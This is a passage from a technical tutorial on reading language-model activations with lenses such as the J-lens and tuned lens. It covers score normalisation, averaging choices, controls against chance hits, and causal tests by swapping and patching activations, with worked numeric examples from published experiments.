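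Their description of the method doesn't mention rescaling the inner product, which grows with the length of the token's J-lens vector. For a direction of length 1, a token whose vector has length 2 and cosine 0.3 with the direction scores 0.6, while one whose vector has length 1 and cosine 0.5 scores 0.5. Tokens with long vectors can therefore appear at either end of many rankings. Subtracting each token's average score over random directions of the same length, or ranking by cosine similarity, would show how much of the pattern is specific to the assistant direction.

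A token's average score over all the languages would be a better reference for finding out how the languages differ. In a separate analysis, Yoo and colleagues approximated each direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, and in 26 languages the first vector chosen was the one for "recommendations" or "policies". Subtracting the average would remove such shared content and bring out words such as "adherence", which the researchers single out for Chinese. The directions also differ in length (28.25 for Chinese and 23.17 for English), so they should be scaled to the same length first.

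Dividing the corrected score by the standard deviation over the reference prompts shows whether a change is large compared with the usual variation, and makes measures with different units comparable. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. They tracked the J-lens score for the word "python" and the score of a probe for real Python code, after removing the J-lens directions from the probe. Across four experiments of this kind, the instruction typically raised the word's score by several standard deviations over a baseline without the instruction, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

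The description of these scores doesn't specify whether the standard deviation is over texts, token positions or layers. This choice can double a score. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 over texts and 0.5 over positions, a rise of 2 is two standard deviations over texts but four over positions. A word can also rise by several standard deviations and still rank in the thousands if its score hardly varies between reference prompts.

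Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't affect some evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues judged each score by the probability that a response with the sign scores higher than one without it. Subtracting a word list's average over reference prompts would not change this probability, because it would shift every response's score by the same amount, even after averaging over a fixed set of layers. Subtracting the score of control words in the same cell can change it, because those words' probabilities differ between responses.

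### Percentile, log rank and reciprocal rank

Ranks need no further normalisation within a cell, but papers often convert them before averaging or plotting. The conversions treat the top of the list very differently. For a vocabulary of 50,000:

| Rank | Percentile | Log rank (base 10) | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 99.80% | 2 | 0.01 |
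| 1,000 | 98.00% | 3 | 0.001 |
| 25,000 | 50.00% | 4.4 | 0.00004 |

Percentiles make ranks comparable across vocabularies of different sizes, but ranks 1 and 1,000 are almost indistinguishable on a plot from 0% to 100%. Percentiles are informative mainly for early layers, where the question is whether a word ranks in the top half of the vocabulary.

Reciprocal rank gives the most weight to changes near the top. Falling from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the score by 0.5, while falling from rank 10 to the bottom of the vocabulary lowers it by only about 0.1. This is useful when only the first few words matter. The logarithm of the rank is a compromise in which every tenfold change counts equally, and it's usually the best choice for following a word from a rank in the thousands into the top ten.

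Gurnee and colleagues used reciprocal ranks to measure how well a model reports a concept added to its activations. They plotted the median over 100 concepts against the strength of the addition, with a band for the middle half of the concepts. Converting ranks to reciprocal ranks has little effect on a median, since the concept in the middle by rank is also in the middle by reciprocal rank. The conversion matters a great deal for a mean. For ranks 1 and 100, averaging the ranks gives 50.5, averaging their logs gives the equivalent of rank 10, and averaging their reciprocals gives the equivalent of about rank 2.

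### Scaling a curve to its own maximum

Dividing a word's probability at each layer by its highest probability across layers gives a curve that peaks at 1. This sometimes makes it easier to compare the layers where two words peak, if one word is much more probable than the other. But a curve of pure noise also peaks at 1 after this scaling. If "spider" peaks at 40% in layer 22 and "guitar" at 0.004% in layer 9, their scaled curves reach the same height. Printing each original maximum beside its curve keeps readers from taking the two as equally strong.

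The scaling only makes sense for quantities with a real zero, such as probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing by the highest value reverses their order. If the highest value is −2 and another layer has −8, the scaled values are 1 and 4, and the weaker layer gets the larger number. Scaling doesn't work for logits either, because adding a constant to all the logits in a cell changes the ratio.

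The result also depends on which layers are included. If a word is the model's final answer, its maximum is usually in the last few layers, so including them makes its earlier values look small.

A common threshold gives a fairer comparison of timing, because the order doesn't depend on how high each number's own peak is. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42 and the answer is 49. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the J-lens rank of all three numbers. The intermediate result 21 reached rank 1 first, around layer 71 on their scale from 0 to 100. It was followed by 42 about eight layers later, and 49 reached rank 1 only in the final layers.

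Scaling between two reference runs is more informative than scaling to a maximum. Datta and colleagues do this when they run a prompt, run a version with a different word or letter, and copy an activation from the original run into the altered one. Their score is

(patched − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the logit difference in favour of the original prompt's correct count. A score of 0 means that copying the activation had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. If the original run gives 2, the altered run −1 and the patched run 0.5, the score is 0.5.

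The ratio becomes unstable when the two reference runs give similar values. If they differ by only 0.05, a change of 0.1 gives a score of 2. Datta and colleagues therefore use only pairs that differ by more than 0.5 and in which the original run favours the correct count. This rule is sensible, but it selects prompts on which the model does fairly well, and the models answered only about a third of all questions correctly. A paper that uses such a rule should state how many pairs it excludes.

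### The area under pass@k

Any single cut-off, such as the top ten, is somewhat arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues avoid relying on one when they compare lenses. They plot pass@k, the share of test items whose intermediate concept is among the top k tokens at any layer, against log k. They then take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

The formula follows from considering one item at a time. Let r be the concept's best rank at any layer, and let K be the largest k on the plot. For this item, pass@k is 0 while k is below r and 1 from r onwards. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is therefore at height 1 from log r to log K, which gives an area of log K − log r. The whole axis runs from log 1, which is 0, to log K. Dividing the area by this width gives

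item score = 1 − log(r) / log(K)

An item with r above K scores 0. A lens's score is the average over all items, because pass@k is an average over items. The base of the logarithm cancels.

Four items with best ranks of 1, 3, 30 and 1,000 give:

| Best rank | Score with K = 1,000 | Score with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.51 |

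The ranks are the same in both columns, so the two averages differ only because of K. K can also change which lens scores higher. Suppose one lens gives two concepts ranks of 1 and 1,000, and another gives both a rank of 10. With K = 50, the first lens averages 0.50 and the second 0.41. With K = 1,000, the first still averages 0.50, but the second averages 0.67.

The area is easier to interpret as a rank. Raising K to the power of 1 minus the area gives the geometric mean of the best ranks, with any rank above K counted as K. In the example, 0.59 corresponds to a typical rank of about 17, and 0.51 to about 10.

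Code that computes pass@k at only a few values of k gives a different area from the exact formula. With k = 1, 10 and 100 joined by straight lines, a concept at rank 2 and one at rank 10 both score 0.75. The exact formula gives 0.85 and 0.50.

Gurnee and colleagues state the logarithmic axis, the scaling and the any-layer rule, but describe the cut-offs only as a range of values. Readers can therefore use the reported areas to rank the lenses against each other under one rule, but can't convert them into typical ranks or compare them with areas from another paper. Gurnee and colleagues also published their prompts and an implementation of the lens, so others can compute the score on open models with a stated K. The number of layers also belongs in the description, because the best rank over many layers is lower by chance alone than the rank at one layer.

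### Averaging before or after normalising

Most published scores are both normalised and averaged over prompts, layers or spellings. Averaging before or after a subtraction gives the same result, provided all the averages use the same items. With division, logarithms, ranks, maxima and thresholds, the order generally affects the result.

A word's scores at two layers on two prompts show how much this matters. At layer 10, the word scores very well on prompt A and badly on prompt B. At layer 20, it has the same moderate scores on both prompts: a logit of 11, a probability of 2% and a rank of 8.

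| Quantity averaged | Layer 10, prompt A | Layer 10, prompt B | Layer 10 average | Layer 20 average | Stronger layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 20 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Log-probability | ln 50% | ln 0.002% | ln 0.32% | ln 2% | 20 |
| Probability | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 2% | 10 |
| Rank | 1 | 900 | 450.5 | 8 | 20 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 10 |

Averaging probabilities or reciprocal ranks favours a layer with one very strong result, while averaging log-probabilities or ranks penalises a layer with one very weak result. Raw logits are the least useful to average because their mean also depends on each cell's arbitrary additive constant.

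Candidate shares raise the same problem. If "spider" and "ant" have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 at one layer and 0.0001 and 0.0009 at another, the shares of "spider" are 80% and 10%, which average 45%. Averaging the probabilities before computing the share gives 80%, because layers where the two words have more probability get more weight. Averaging the shares weights all layers equally, including those where both words have almost no probability.

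#### Spellings and synonyms

How the words are combined can change a score as much as which words are chosen. Gurnee and colleagues average the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation". Donnelly and colleagues describe their scores as the log of the probability mass on a list of words, which suggests that they add the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If two words have probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, the average log-probability corresponds to 0.1%, while the sum is 1.01%. One probable word is enough to make the sum high, but the average is high only when both words are fairly probable.

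Sums also grow with the length of the list. If 100 control words each have a probability of 0.001%, their sum is 0.1%, but their average log-probability still corresponds to 0.001%. Subtracting the controls gives a score of 4.6 with averages and 2.3 with sums. The sum is usually better for different spellings of one word, since a model that gives "Spider" a high probability shouldn't score lower because it gives "spider" a low one. The average is better for a list of separate signs that should appear together.

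#### Layers and prompts

Nadaf and Gurnee et al. both select the best layer, but at different stages. Nadaf calculates the share of examples at each layer whose correct answer is in the top ten, then takes the layer with the highest share. Nadaf counts the logit lens as successful on a task if that share exceeds 10%. Gurnee et al. select the best layer separately for each item, then average across items.

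If each of ten prompts has its answer in the top ten at a different layer, the share of prompts with the answer in the top ten is 10% at each of those layers. The lens then fails on this task under Nadaf's rule but succeeds on all ten prompts under the any-layer rule. Nadaf reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a function vector produced the right behaviour although the logit lens failed. Under the any-layer rule, the lens's accuracy would be the same or higher, so there could be fewer such cases. Nadaf's rule is stricter, and it's preferable for claiming that a particular layer holds the answer.

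Gurnee and colleagues gave a model lists of unrelated words and counted how many it represented at once. They found about six when they used each word's best rank across the workspace layers, but only one or two at a single layer. They attribute the difference to different layers holding different words, which is plausible, but a count over many layers also allows more chance hits.

For another measurement, the researchers used the median rank over layers instead of the best rank. Users described hazards without recognising them, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, and the researchers tracked words like "danger" and "toxic". They took each word's median rank over the workspace layers at each token, then kept the best median across the user's message. If a word ranks first at two of five layers and 500th at the other three, its best rank is 1 but its median rank is 500. A good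 median rank therefore requires the word to be prominent at about half the layers, so a hit at one isolated layer is not enough.

#### Weighted averages

Weights can also determine the result. Datta and colleagues combine restoration scores with an average that weights each score by its own size, so that many values near zero don't hide a strong effect. Suppose a component scores 0.8 on one prompt template and 0.1 on four others. The ordinary mean is 0.24, and the weighted mean is

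(0.8² + 4 × 0.1²) / (0.8 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.57

The weighted mean helps find components that matter on some templates, but it overstates how much this one matters on a typical template. Reporting the ordinary mean as well would show the difference.

An average cannot distinguish a consistent result from a mixture of opposite ones. In their experiment with blended concepts, Gurnee and colleagues chose the blend at which the average response leaned towards neither concept, then plotted the individual shares. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares measured with the J-lens were mostly near 0 or 1, so on most runs the activation represented mainly one concept.

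## Controls: how often such words would appear anyway

A grid of readouts contains thousands of words, and a few of them will fit almost any hypothesis. Finding "spider" in the top ten somewhere in the grid is weak evidence that the model inferred it, unless we know how often the word appears there for prompts that don't require that inference.

### How a search produces hits

Suppose that every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely to take any rank. A given word then lands in the top ten of one cell with a probability of 10/50,000, or 0.02%. A grid of 25 layers and 20 token positions has 500 cells, and the probability that the word reaches the top ten in at least one of them is

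1 − (1 − 0.0002)^500 ≈ 9.5%

With a list of 20 words, the probability of at least one hit rises to about 0.4% in a single cell and to 86% across the grid.

| Cells searched | One given word | Any of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 1% | 18% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A researcher who searches the readouts from one short prompt for any of 20 words about deception will usually find one, even if the readouts are random.

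These figures assume that cells are independent and tokens are equally likely, but neither is true of real readouts. Neighbouring layers and positions hold similar vectors, so their hits tend to occur together. If hits came in blocks of ten cells, a grid of 500 would behave like one of 50, and the chance of finding any of the 20 words would be 18% instead of 86%. Some words also appear more often than others. A word that reaches the top ten in 1% of cells in ordinary text would appear in more than 99% of grids of 500 independent cells. Clustering makes the uniform figures too high and unequal word frequencies can make them too low, so they are only a warning about chance hits. Measuring the real rate requires running the same search, with the same words, cells and cut-off, on prompts where the concept should be absent.

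Reading fewer cells also reduces chance appearances. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played characters other than its usual persona, and some transcripts ran to about 8,000 tokens. Searching all their positions at 14 layers would turn up any given word about 22 times by uniform chance. The researchers instead looked only at the token that opens each of the model's turns and ranked words by their median over layers.

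### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Matched prompts without the concept | The topic or the format brings up the word |
| The same word list on unrelated text | Some words on the list rank high everywhere, or the search is very wide |
| Identical tokens under a different instruction | The text brings up the word, whatever the task |
| Swapped labels | Any word of the right kind would have scored a hit |
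| The readout of an average activation | The lens favours the word |
| A check for the word in the prompt | The readout repeats or associates what the model has just read |

For the spider prompt, a matched prompt might ask for the colour of the dust that gathers on old webs. If "spider" ranks equally high there, association with "webs" is enough to explain its rank. Braun and colleagues used stricter matching to study kinds of uncertainty. They wrote minimal pairs of prompts that induce a kind of uncertainty without naming it. They then contrasted the activations from each pair, which cancels out whatever the two prompts share, and applied the J-lens to the result. For ambiguity, the resulting direction still promoted "ambiguous" and "ambiguity".

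To swap labels, a researcher scores each readout for the other prompts' concepts. Suppose there are 20 prompts, each with its own concept, and the right concept reaches the top ten in 12 of the 20 readouts. Pairing each readout with the 19 wrong concepts gives 380 mismatched pairs. If 38 of these are also hits, the false-positive rate is 10%, and about 2 of the 12 hits would be expected by chance. This control requires no new readouts or words.

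A shuffled comparison can change how a number should be interpreted. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence. At tokens where one topic was in the J-lens's top ten, the other was there too in 46% of cases. The figure was 53% when the researchers took the second topic's readouts from a different prompt, so the two topics occupied tokens almost independently, and the 46% is not evidence that they go together. When the second task was a sum instead, the figures were 9% and 29%, so the model's answer to the sum and the held topic tended to appear at different tokens.

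The average-activation control averages the residual stream at a layer over many texts and applies the lens to the result. Words rank high in this readout because of the lens itself or because of what all activations have in common. The average-subtracted score described earlier corrects for these effects token by token.

The last check has to cover synonyms and related phrases as well as the exact word, because they can have the same effect. In the roleplay experiment, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of the model's turns. "Disclaimer" never appeared in the transcripts and "fiction" appeared only rarely, so the readouts were not simply repeating the text. Neither "disclaimer" nor "fictional" ranked high when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, or when the base model processed the same transcripts.

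### What to fix before looking

Controls lose their value if the researcher chooses the words, layers or positions after seeing which ones give hits. If each analysis has a 10% chance of a false positive, someone who tries five independent word lists and reports the best result has a 41% chance of reporting a false positive.

Published word lists are one safeguard. Braun and colleagues took their terms for uncertainty and certainty from two existing lexicons, removed those longer than one token, and used a language model to sort the rest into categories. If no suitable list exists, one can choose the words using half of the prompts and count them on the other half. One can choose layers and positions the same way.

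Confidence intervals should use the prompt as the sampling unit. For example, suppose there are ten prompts with 50 cells each, and a word reaches the top ten in 30 cells of each of two prompts and in none of the others. Its rate is 60 of 500 cells, or 12%. Treating the cells as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. Resampling the ten prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's cells together, gives an interval of 0% to 30%. The wider interval is more appropriate because all 60 hits come from only two prompts.

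Even prompts may not be fully independent. If 40 prompts differ only in one noun, an interval over them shows how much the result varies between nouns, but not how much it would change if the instruction were worded differently.

### Instructions and the mention of a word

In the citrus experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Copying the same sentence without that instruction is a good control, and the target almost never appeared there. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and position, which leaves many opportunities for a hit by chance. Because the baseline was still near zero, chance and the copied text explain very few of the hits.

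However, the instruction also names the topic. To separate the effect of the mention from that of the instruction, the researchers added a condition in which the prompt mentions the target but doesn't tell the model to think about it. On the category and arithmetic tasks, the target ranked first on most trials with the mention alone, and an explicit instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Most of the instruction's apparent effect is therefore priming from the mention. With only the no-instruction baseline for comparison, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the model can think about a topic on request.

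Instructions that lower the rate are better evidence of control. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task made the target appear much less often than in the mention condition, on every model tested. Forbidding the model to think about the target left the rate roughly the same as in the mention condition. All three conditions name the target, so the difference must come from the wording around it. Gurnee and colleagues used five to eight phrasings per condition, which makes it less likely that one odd sentence produced the result.

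A second experiment keeps the passage fixed and changes the question asked before it. In one passage that leads up to an adjective, the model was asked which word comes next and answered "unacceptable". Neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the top ten at any token of the passage. When the model was instead asked for the next word's part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Passages that tested tense, British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone gave a similar pattern.

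This design rules out the passage itself as the source of the label, and the number of cells is the same under both questions, but the label could still come from the question. "Part of speech" might bring up "adjective", "noun" and "verb" whatever the passage requires. If the label depends on the passage as well, then under the same question "adjective" should appear more often for passages that lead up to an adjective than for passages that lead up to a verb.

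### Three controls for an unspoken objection

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs that a model objects to text written on its behalf. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then started the model's reply with the option it had rejected and took the readout just after "Option A" or "Option B", where the word "BUT", in capitals, stood out.

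Each of their three controls addresses a different explanation:

| Reply that the researchers began | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The option the model prefers | The format of the reply brings up "BUT" |
| A preference that is clearly wrong for a third person, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing higher food costs | Any mismatched preference does |
| A false statement, such as a wrong capital city | Any error does |

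"BUT" was much stronger after the option the model had rejected than in any of the controls or in the base model given the same replies. In both models, other words of conflict, such as "false", "despite" and "although", also appeared after the false statements and the third person's wrong preference. Without these two controls, all of these words would have seemed to mark a violation of the model's own preferences.

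The model's behaviour helps rule out another explanation, that "BUT" just predicts a written objection. After its rejected option, the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the third-person and factual controls, it nearly always corrected the error or stopped, so "BUT" should have been stronger there if it predicted an objection. There is fairly good evidence that something specific to the model's preferences raises this token. What "BUT" means is less certain, because the controls show when a word appears, not what role it plays.

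### Nine prompts about bereavement

In another comparison, users mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Gurnee and colleagues tracked "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" in a post-trained model and its base model. The words ranked higher in the post-trained model while it was processing the user's message.

Both models read the same message, so its wording alone can't explain the difference. Once the models began to reply, the four words reached the top of the readouts in both, and both replies expressed sympathy. This positive control shows that the lens can find these words in the base model when they are present, so the difference is less likely to come from the lens working badly on that model.

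The main weakness is that the set has only nine prompts. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.004 if the post-trained model ranks the words higher on all nine, 0.04 on eight, and 0.18 on seven. Seven out of nine would therefore be compatible with chance. The hazard prompts described earlier show the same pattern, which supports the result better than more cells from the same nine conversations would.

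### "Damn" and the failure to suppress a thought

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the effect of telling a model not to think about something. They chose 40 concepts: 30 famous names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 10 common nouns. A base model and its post-trained version each copied a fixed sentence under an instruction either to think about the concept or not to think about it. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so the researchers took readouts at identical tokens across conditions.

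The concept itself reached the J-lens's top five at some copied token in nearly every trial, whatever the instruction. The researchers then counted "damn" and all words beginning with "fail". The intervals below treat each concept as one trial and use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula near 0% and 100%:

| Word in the top five | Post-trained model, told not to think | Base model, told not to think | Either model, told to think |
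|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning with "fail" | 93% (80–97%) | 17% (9–32%) | 0% (0–9%) |
| "damn" | 82% (68–91%) | 30% (18–45%) | 0% (0–9%) |

For comparison, a ten-token sentence and 14 layers give 140 cells, so a given word would reach the top five in at least one cell in about 1.4% of trials by uniform chance. The search is equally wide in every column, and the differences between columns are far too large for chance.

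Gurnee and colleagues show that the words depend on the instruction and on post-training, but not that the model's failure causes them. The model may be noticing its failure and reacting to it, but they call this interpretation more speculative than those of their roleplay and preference experiments. An instruction beginning "don't" may bring up thoughts of failing whether or not the model fails. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because suppression failed almost every time, leaving hardly any successes for comparison.

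One useful control would be an instruction that the model can easily obey, such as not using capital letters in the copied sentence. If "damn" and "fail" still appear, they accompany prohibitions in general. The "irrelevant to this task" wording allows a second test because it suppresses the concept on only some trials. If the words track failure, they should appear mainly on the trials where the concept also appears. Either test should use more than one copied sentence, since the intervals in the table cover only variation between concepts.

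### Do early layers guess frequent tokens?

A broader claim about how models work also lacks a baseline. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers guess common words, and that later layers replace these guesses as they take in more context. They applied the tuned lens to four open models on extracts from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases, but those tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. When the first-layer guess was one of these tokens, it differed from the final prediction about 80% of the time.

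The tuned lens could produce this pattern through its learned constant, without any guess in the activation. Suppose an early activation contains almost nothing about the next token. The lens then does best by returning one fixed distribution q. Up to a term that doesn't depend on q, its average KL divergence from the model's final distributions is

−Σ p̄(v) log q(v)

where p̄(v) is the average final probability of token v. This sum is smallest when q equals p̄, so the best fixed readout ranks tokens by how probable they are on average. Common words come first even though the lens has ignored its input.

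Gurnee and colleagues found almost exactly this in Anthropic's models. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and once they removed the constant, its readouts were nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output in these layers therefore came from the constant alone.

That finding may not carry over to the four open models, and Gupta and colleagues did consider whether the lens was responsible. First, they averaged each token's lens probability over many texts and compared it with the average at the final layer. The two matched closely for the tuned lens, so they concluded that it doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability. But a lens that ignored its input and always returned the final-layer average, p̄, would pass this test perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that a lens uses its input.

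They also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, since the loss function is the same throughout, whereas frequent tokens dominate only in early layers. But the same training would make the lens rely less on its constant at later layers, where the activations contain more information about the next token.

Their strongest check was to retrain the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. If the reduction applies to the term for "the" in the KL divergence, the best fixed distribution would give the word about a thousandth of its former probability, so the result counts against the lens simply falling back on average word frequencies. But it doesn't rule out the constant, which is a single vector in the residual stream and can't set each token's score separately.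 If the rows of W_U for common words point in similar directions, a constant that raises the scores of "a" and "of" will also raise the score of "the".

Some details suggest that the lens responds to its input. The top token varies between texts, and about a fifth of the frequent first-layer top tokens match the model's final prediction. A lens that always returned the same token would match only as often as the model predicts that token, which is probably much less than a fifth of the time. At the first layer, the activation still mostly reflects the current word, so the lens may have learned which common words tend to follow it.

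Gupta and colleagues report the opposite pattern for the logit lens, which has no constant. Its top tokens in early layers mostly lie outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers, which is reasonable, but the pattern still depends on the lens. The tuned lens's constant approximates what later layers add on average. If the constant supplies the frequent tokens, the preference for them may come from those later layers, which is nearly the reverse of the claim.

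Gupta and colleagues also copied activations from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice task. When they did this after early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters, but after later layers it gave a sentiment label. This result doesn't depend on a lens and supports their account of when a model settles on a set of answers, but it doesn't test the claim about frequent tokens.

The constant could also affect their finding that function words such as "the" first reach rank 1 around layer 5, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. If a lens ranks "the" first in most early readouts, then "the" will seem to reach rank 1 early whenever it is the final prediction. A control would count how often "the" ranks first at the same layer when the final prediction is something else.

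One could test this by applying the tuned lens at each early layer to three activations: the actual one, the layer's average, and one from a different text. All three readouts may list frequent tokens, so one should compare them by how well they predict the model's output on the actual text. If the first does no better than the other two, the lens is not using its input. If it does better, one could train another lens with the constant fixed at zero. Frequent tokens should still dominate its early readouts if the activation itself favours them, and largely disappear if the constant was supplying them.

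## Testing whether the model uses what the readout shows

Good controls can show that "spider" appears in the readouts because the prompt calls for a spider, but not that the model works out the number of legs from it. A concept is readable if a lens can turn part of the activation into the right word. The model uses the concept only if later layers respond to that part of the activation and the answer depends on their response. A lens replaces the later layers with a fixed map, so its readout doesn't show what those layers do in a given run. To find out, a researcher has to change the activation partway through the run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the answers with and without the change.

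### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention removes a direction from the activation h. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the result is h − (h·v)v. Belrose and colleagues instead set the component along v to its average over many texts. Adding the direction with strength α gives h + αv. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the activation. Patching replaces the activation with the one from another prompt.

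| Intervention on the spider prompt | What a changed answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "spider" | The answer needed something along this direction | Any change of this size might have damaged the answer |
| Add "ant" | The direction can influence the answer | The model may not use it at its natural strength |
| Swap "spider" for "ant" and get 6 | Later layers treat the direction as the animal in question | The "ant" direction may already contain some of the answer "6" |
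| Patch in an activation from a prompt about ants | Something in that activation determines the answer | Which of the many differences between the prompts matters |

Patching has an advantage over editing because it inserts a vector the model itself produced, while an edited vector may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Gurnee and colleagues used patching to check the order of the steps in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results affected the answer at the same depths where the J-lens had shown them.

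An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If removing "spider" has no effect, the model may not be using the concept. But there may also be a copy at another token position, or a later layer may recompute the concept from "webs". Researchers therefore often intervene at every position and across a range of layers.

### The swap formula

Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the source concept, "spider", and v_t that of the target, "ant". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the two side by side in a matrix V and computes their coordinates in the activation as

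c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The new activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

The swap needs the pseudoinverse because J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activation contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and other content at right angles to both. The dot product with "ant" is 5 × 0.6 + 1 = 4, compared with 5.6 for "spider", even though the activation contains five times as much "spider" as "ant". The pseudoinverse recovers the coordinates 5 and 1, and the swap exchanges them.

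Multiplying out the formula shows how large the change is:

h′ − h = (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example, this is 4 times the difference between the two vectors. If the source concept is barely present, c_s is close to c_t and the swap changes almost nothing. The test is then weak, so a failed swap isn't evidence that the model ignores the concept.

This matters for an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to different questions, such as replacing France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, and they failed mostly where the source concept was weak in the activation before the swap.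 Some of that pattern follows from the formula alone.

### Swapping what the model reports

In a simpler experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. When the model was about to output "Soccer", they swapped in the vector for "Rugby", and it output "Rugby" instead. The target, meaning the item swapped in, was always outside the model's ten most likely outputs before the swap. Swapping J-lens vectors moved it into the top five in 88% of trials.

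They then tested whether any other representation of the concept would have worked as well. To get a vector for the concept without using the J-lens, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, which is its best approximation as a positive sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. They made all changes the same size.

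| Vectors swapped | Target among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, so most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the activation has little effect on the report. However, the experiment gave the two parts equal sizes. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length (the square root of 0.065), so this enlarged it considerably relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows which direction has more effect per unit of length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

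The remaining 5% disappeared when the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unaltered run. They conclude that the remainder had worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

### Does the lens guarantee its own result?

The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is defined as the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "Rugby". An experiment in which this direction makes the model write "Rugby" might therefore confirm only that the average holds in one more prompt. This objection applies to the 88% figure. It also weakens the contrast between 59% and 5%, because the split assigned whatever most resembled the J-lens vectors to the J-space part.

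That objection is much weaker when the predicted answer is a different word from the one swapped in. Nothing in the definition of the "ant" vector implies that it should produce a 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the true intermediate concept for a random target from the same category. The target's answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the 95% intervals are about 40–67% for Haiku and 56–81% for the other two, so the difference between the models is uncertain, but all three rates are far above what random damage would produce.

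A swap can also change words that precede the planned one. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", although "morning" was not one of the swapped concepts.

These results don't rule out a narrower version of the objection. Because texts often associate ants with six legs, the "ant" vector might overlap with the vector for "6", so swapping in "ant" could also insert the answer. If so, swapping the animals should start to work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers and found that swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping answers. The France experiment also counts against this objection,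 since the "China" vector would have to contain Beijing, the Chinese language and Asia, and each question would have to select the right one.

In the Spanish experiment described earlier, the swap to "French" changed the answers to questions about the language but not the continuation of the passage. A vector that only pushed French words into the output would have changed the continuation too.

Another experiment tests whether the J-lens finds directions the model uses in its reasoning or directions that matter only to the lens. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the intermediate concept from prompts that hinted at it with different clues and asked different questions about it. Swapping the J-space part of this vector produced the target answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder, which held 85–90%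 of the variance, produced the target answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% under clamping.

Gurnee and colleagues take the drop to 6% as evidence that the remainder also works through the J-space. That is plausible, but clamping keeps the old concept in the J-space at full strength in every layer, as well as stopping the new one from entering. Some of the drop could therefore come from competition with the old concept. A cleaner test would hold both concepts at a neutral value, such as their average over unrelated prompts.

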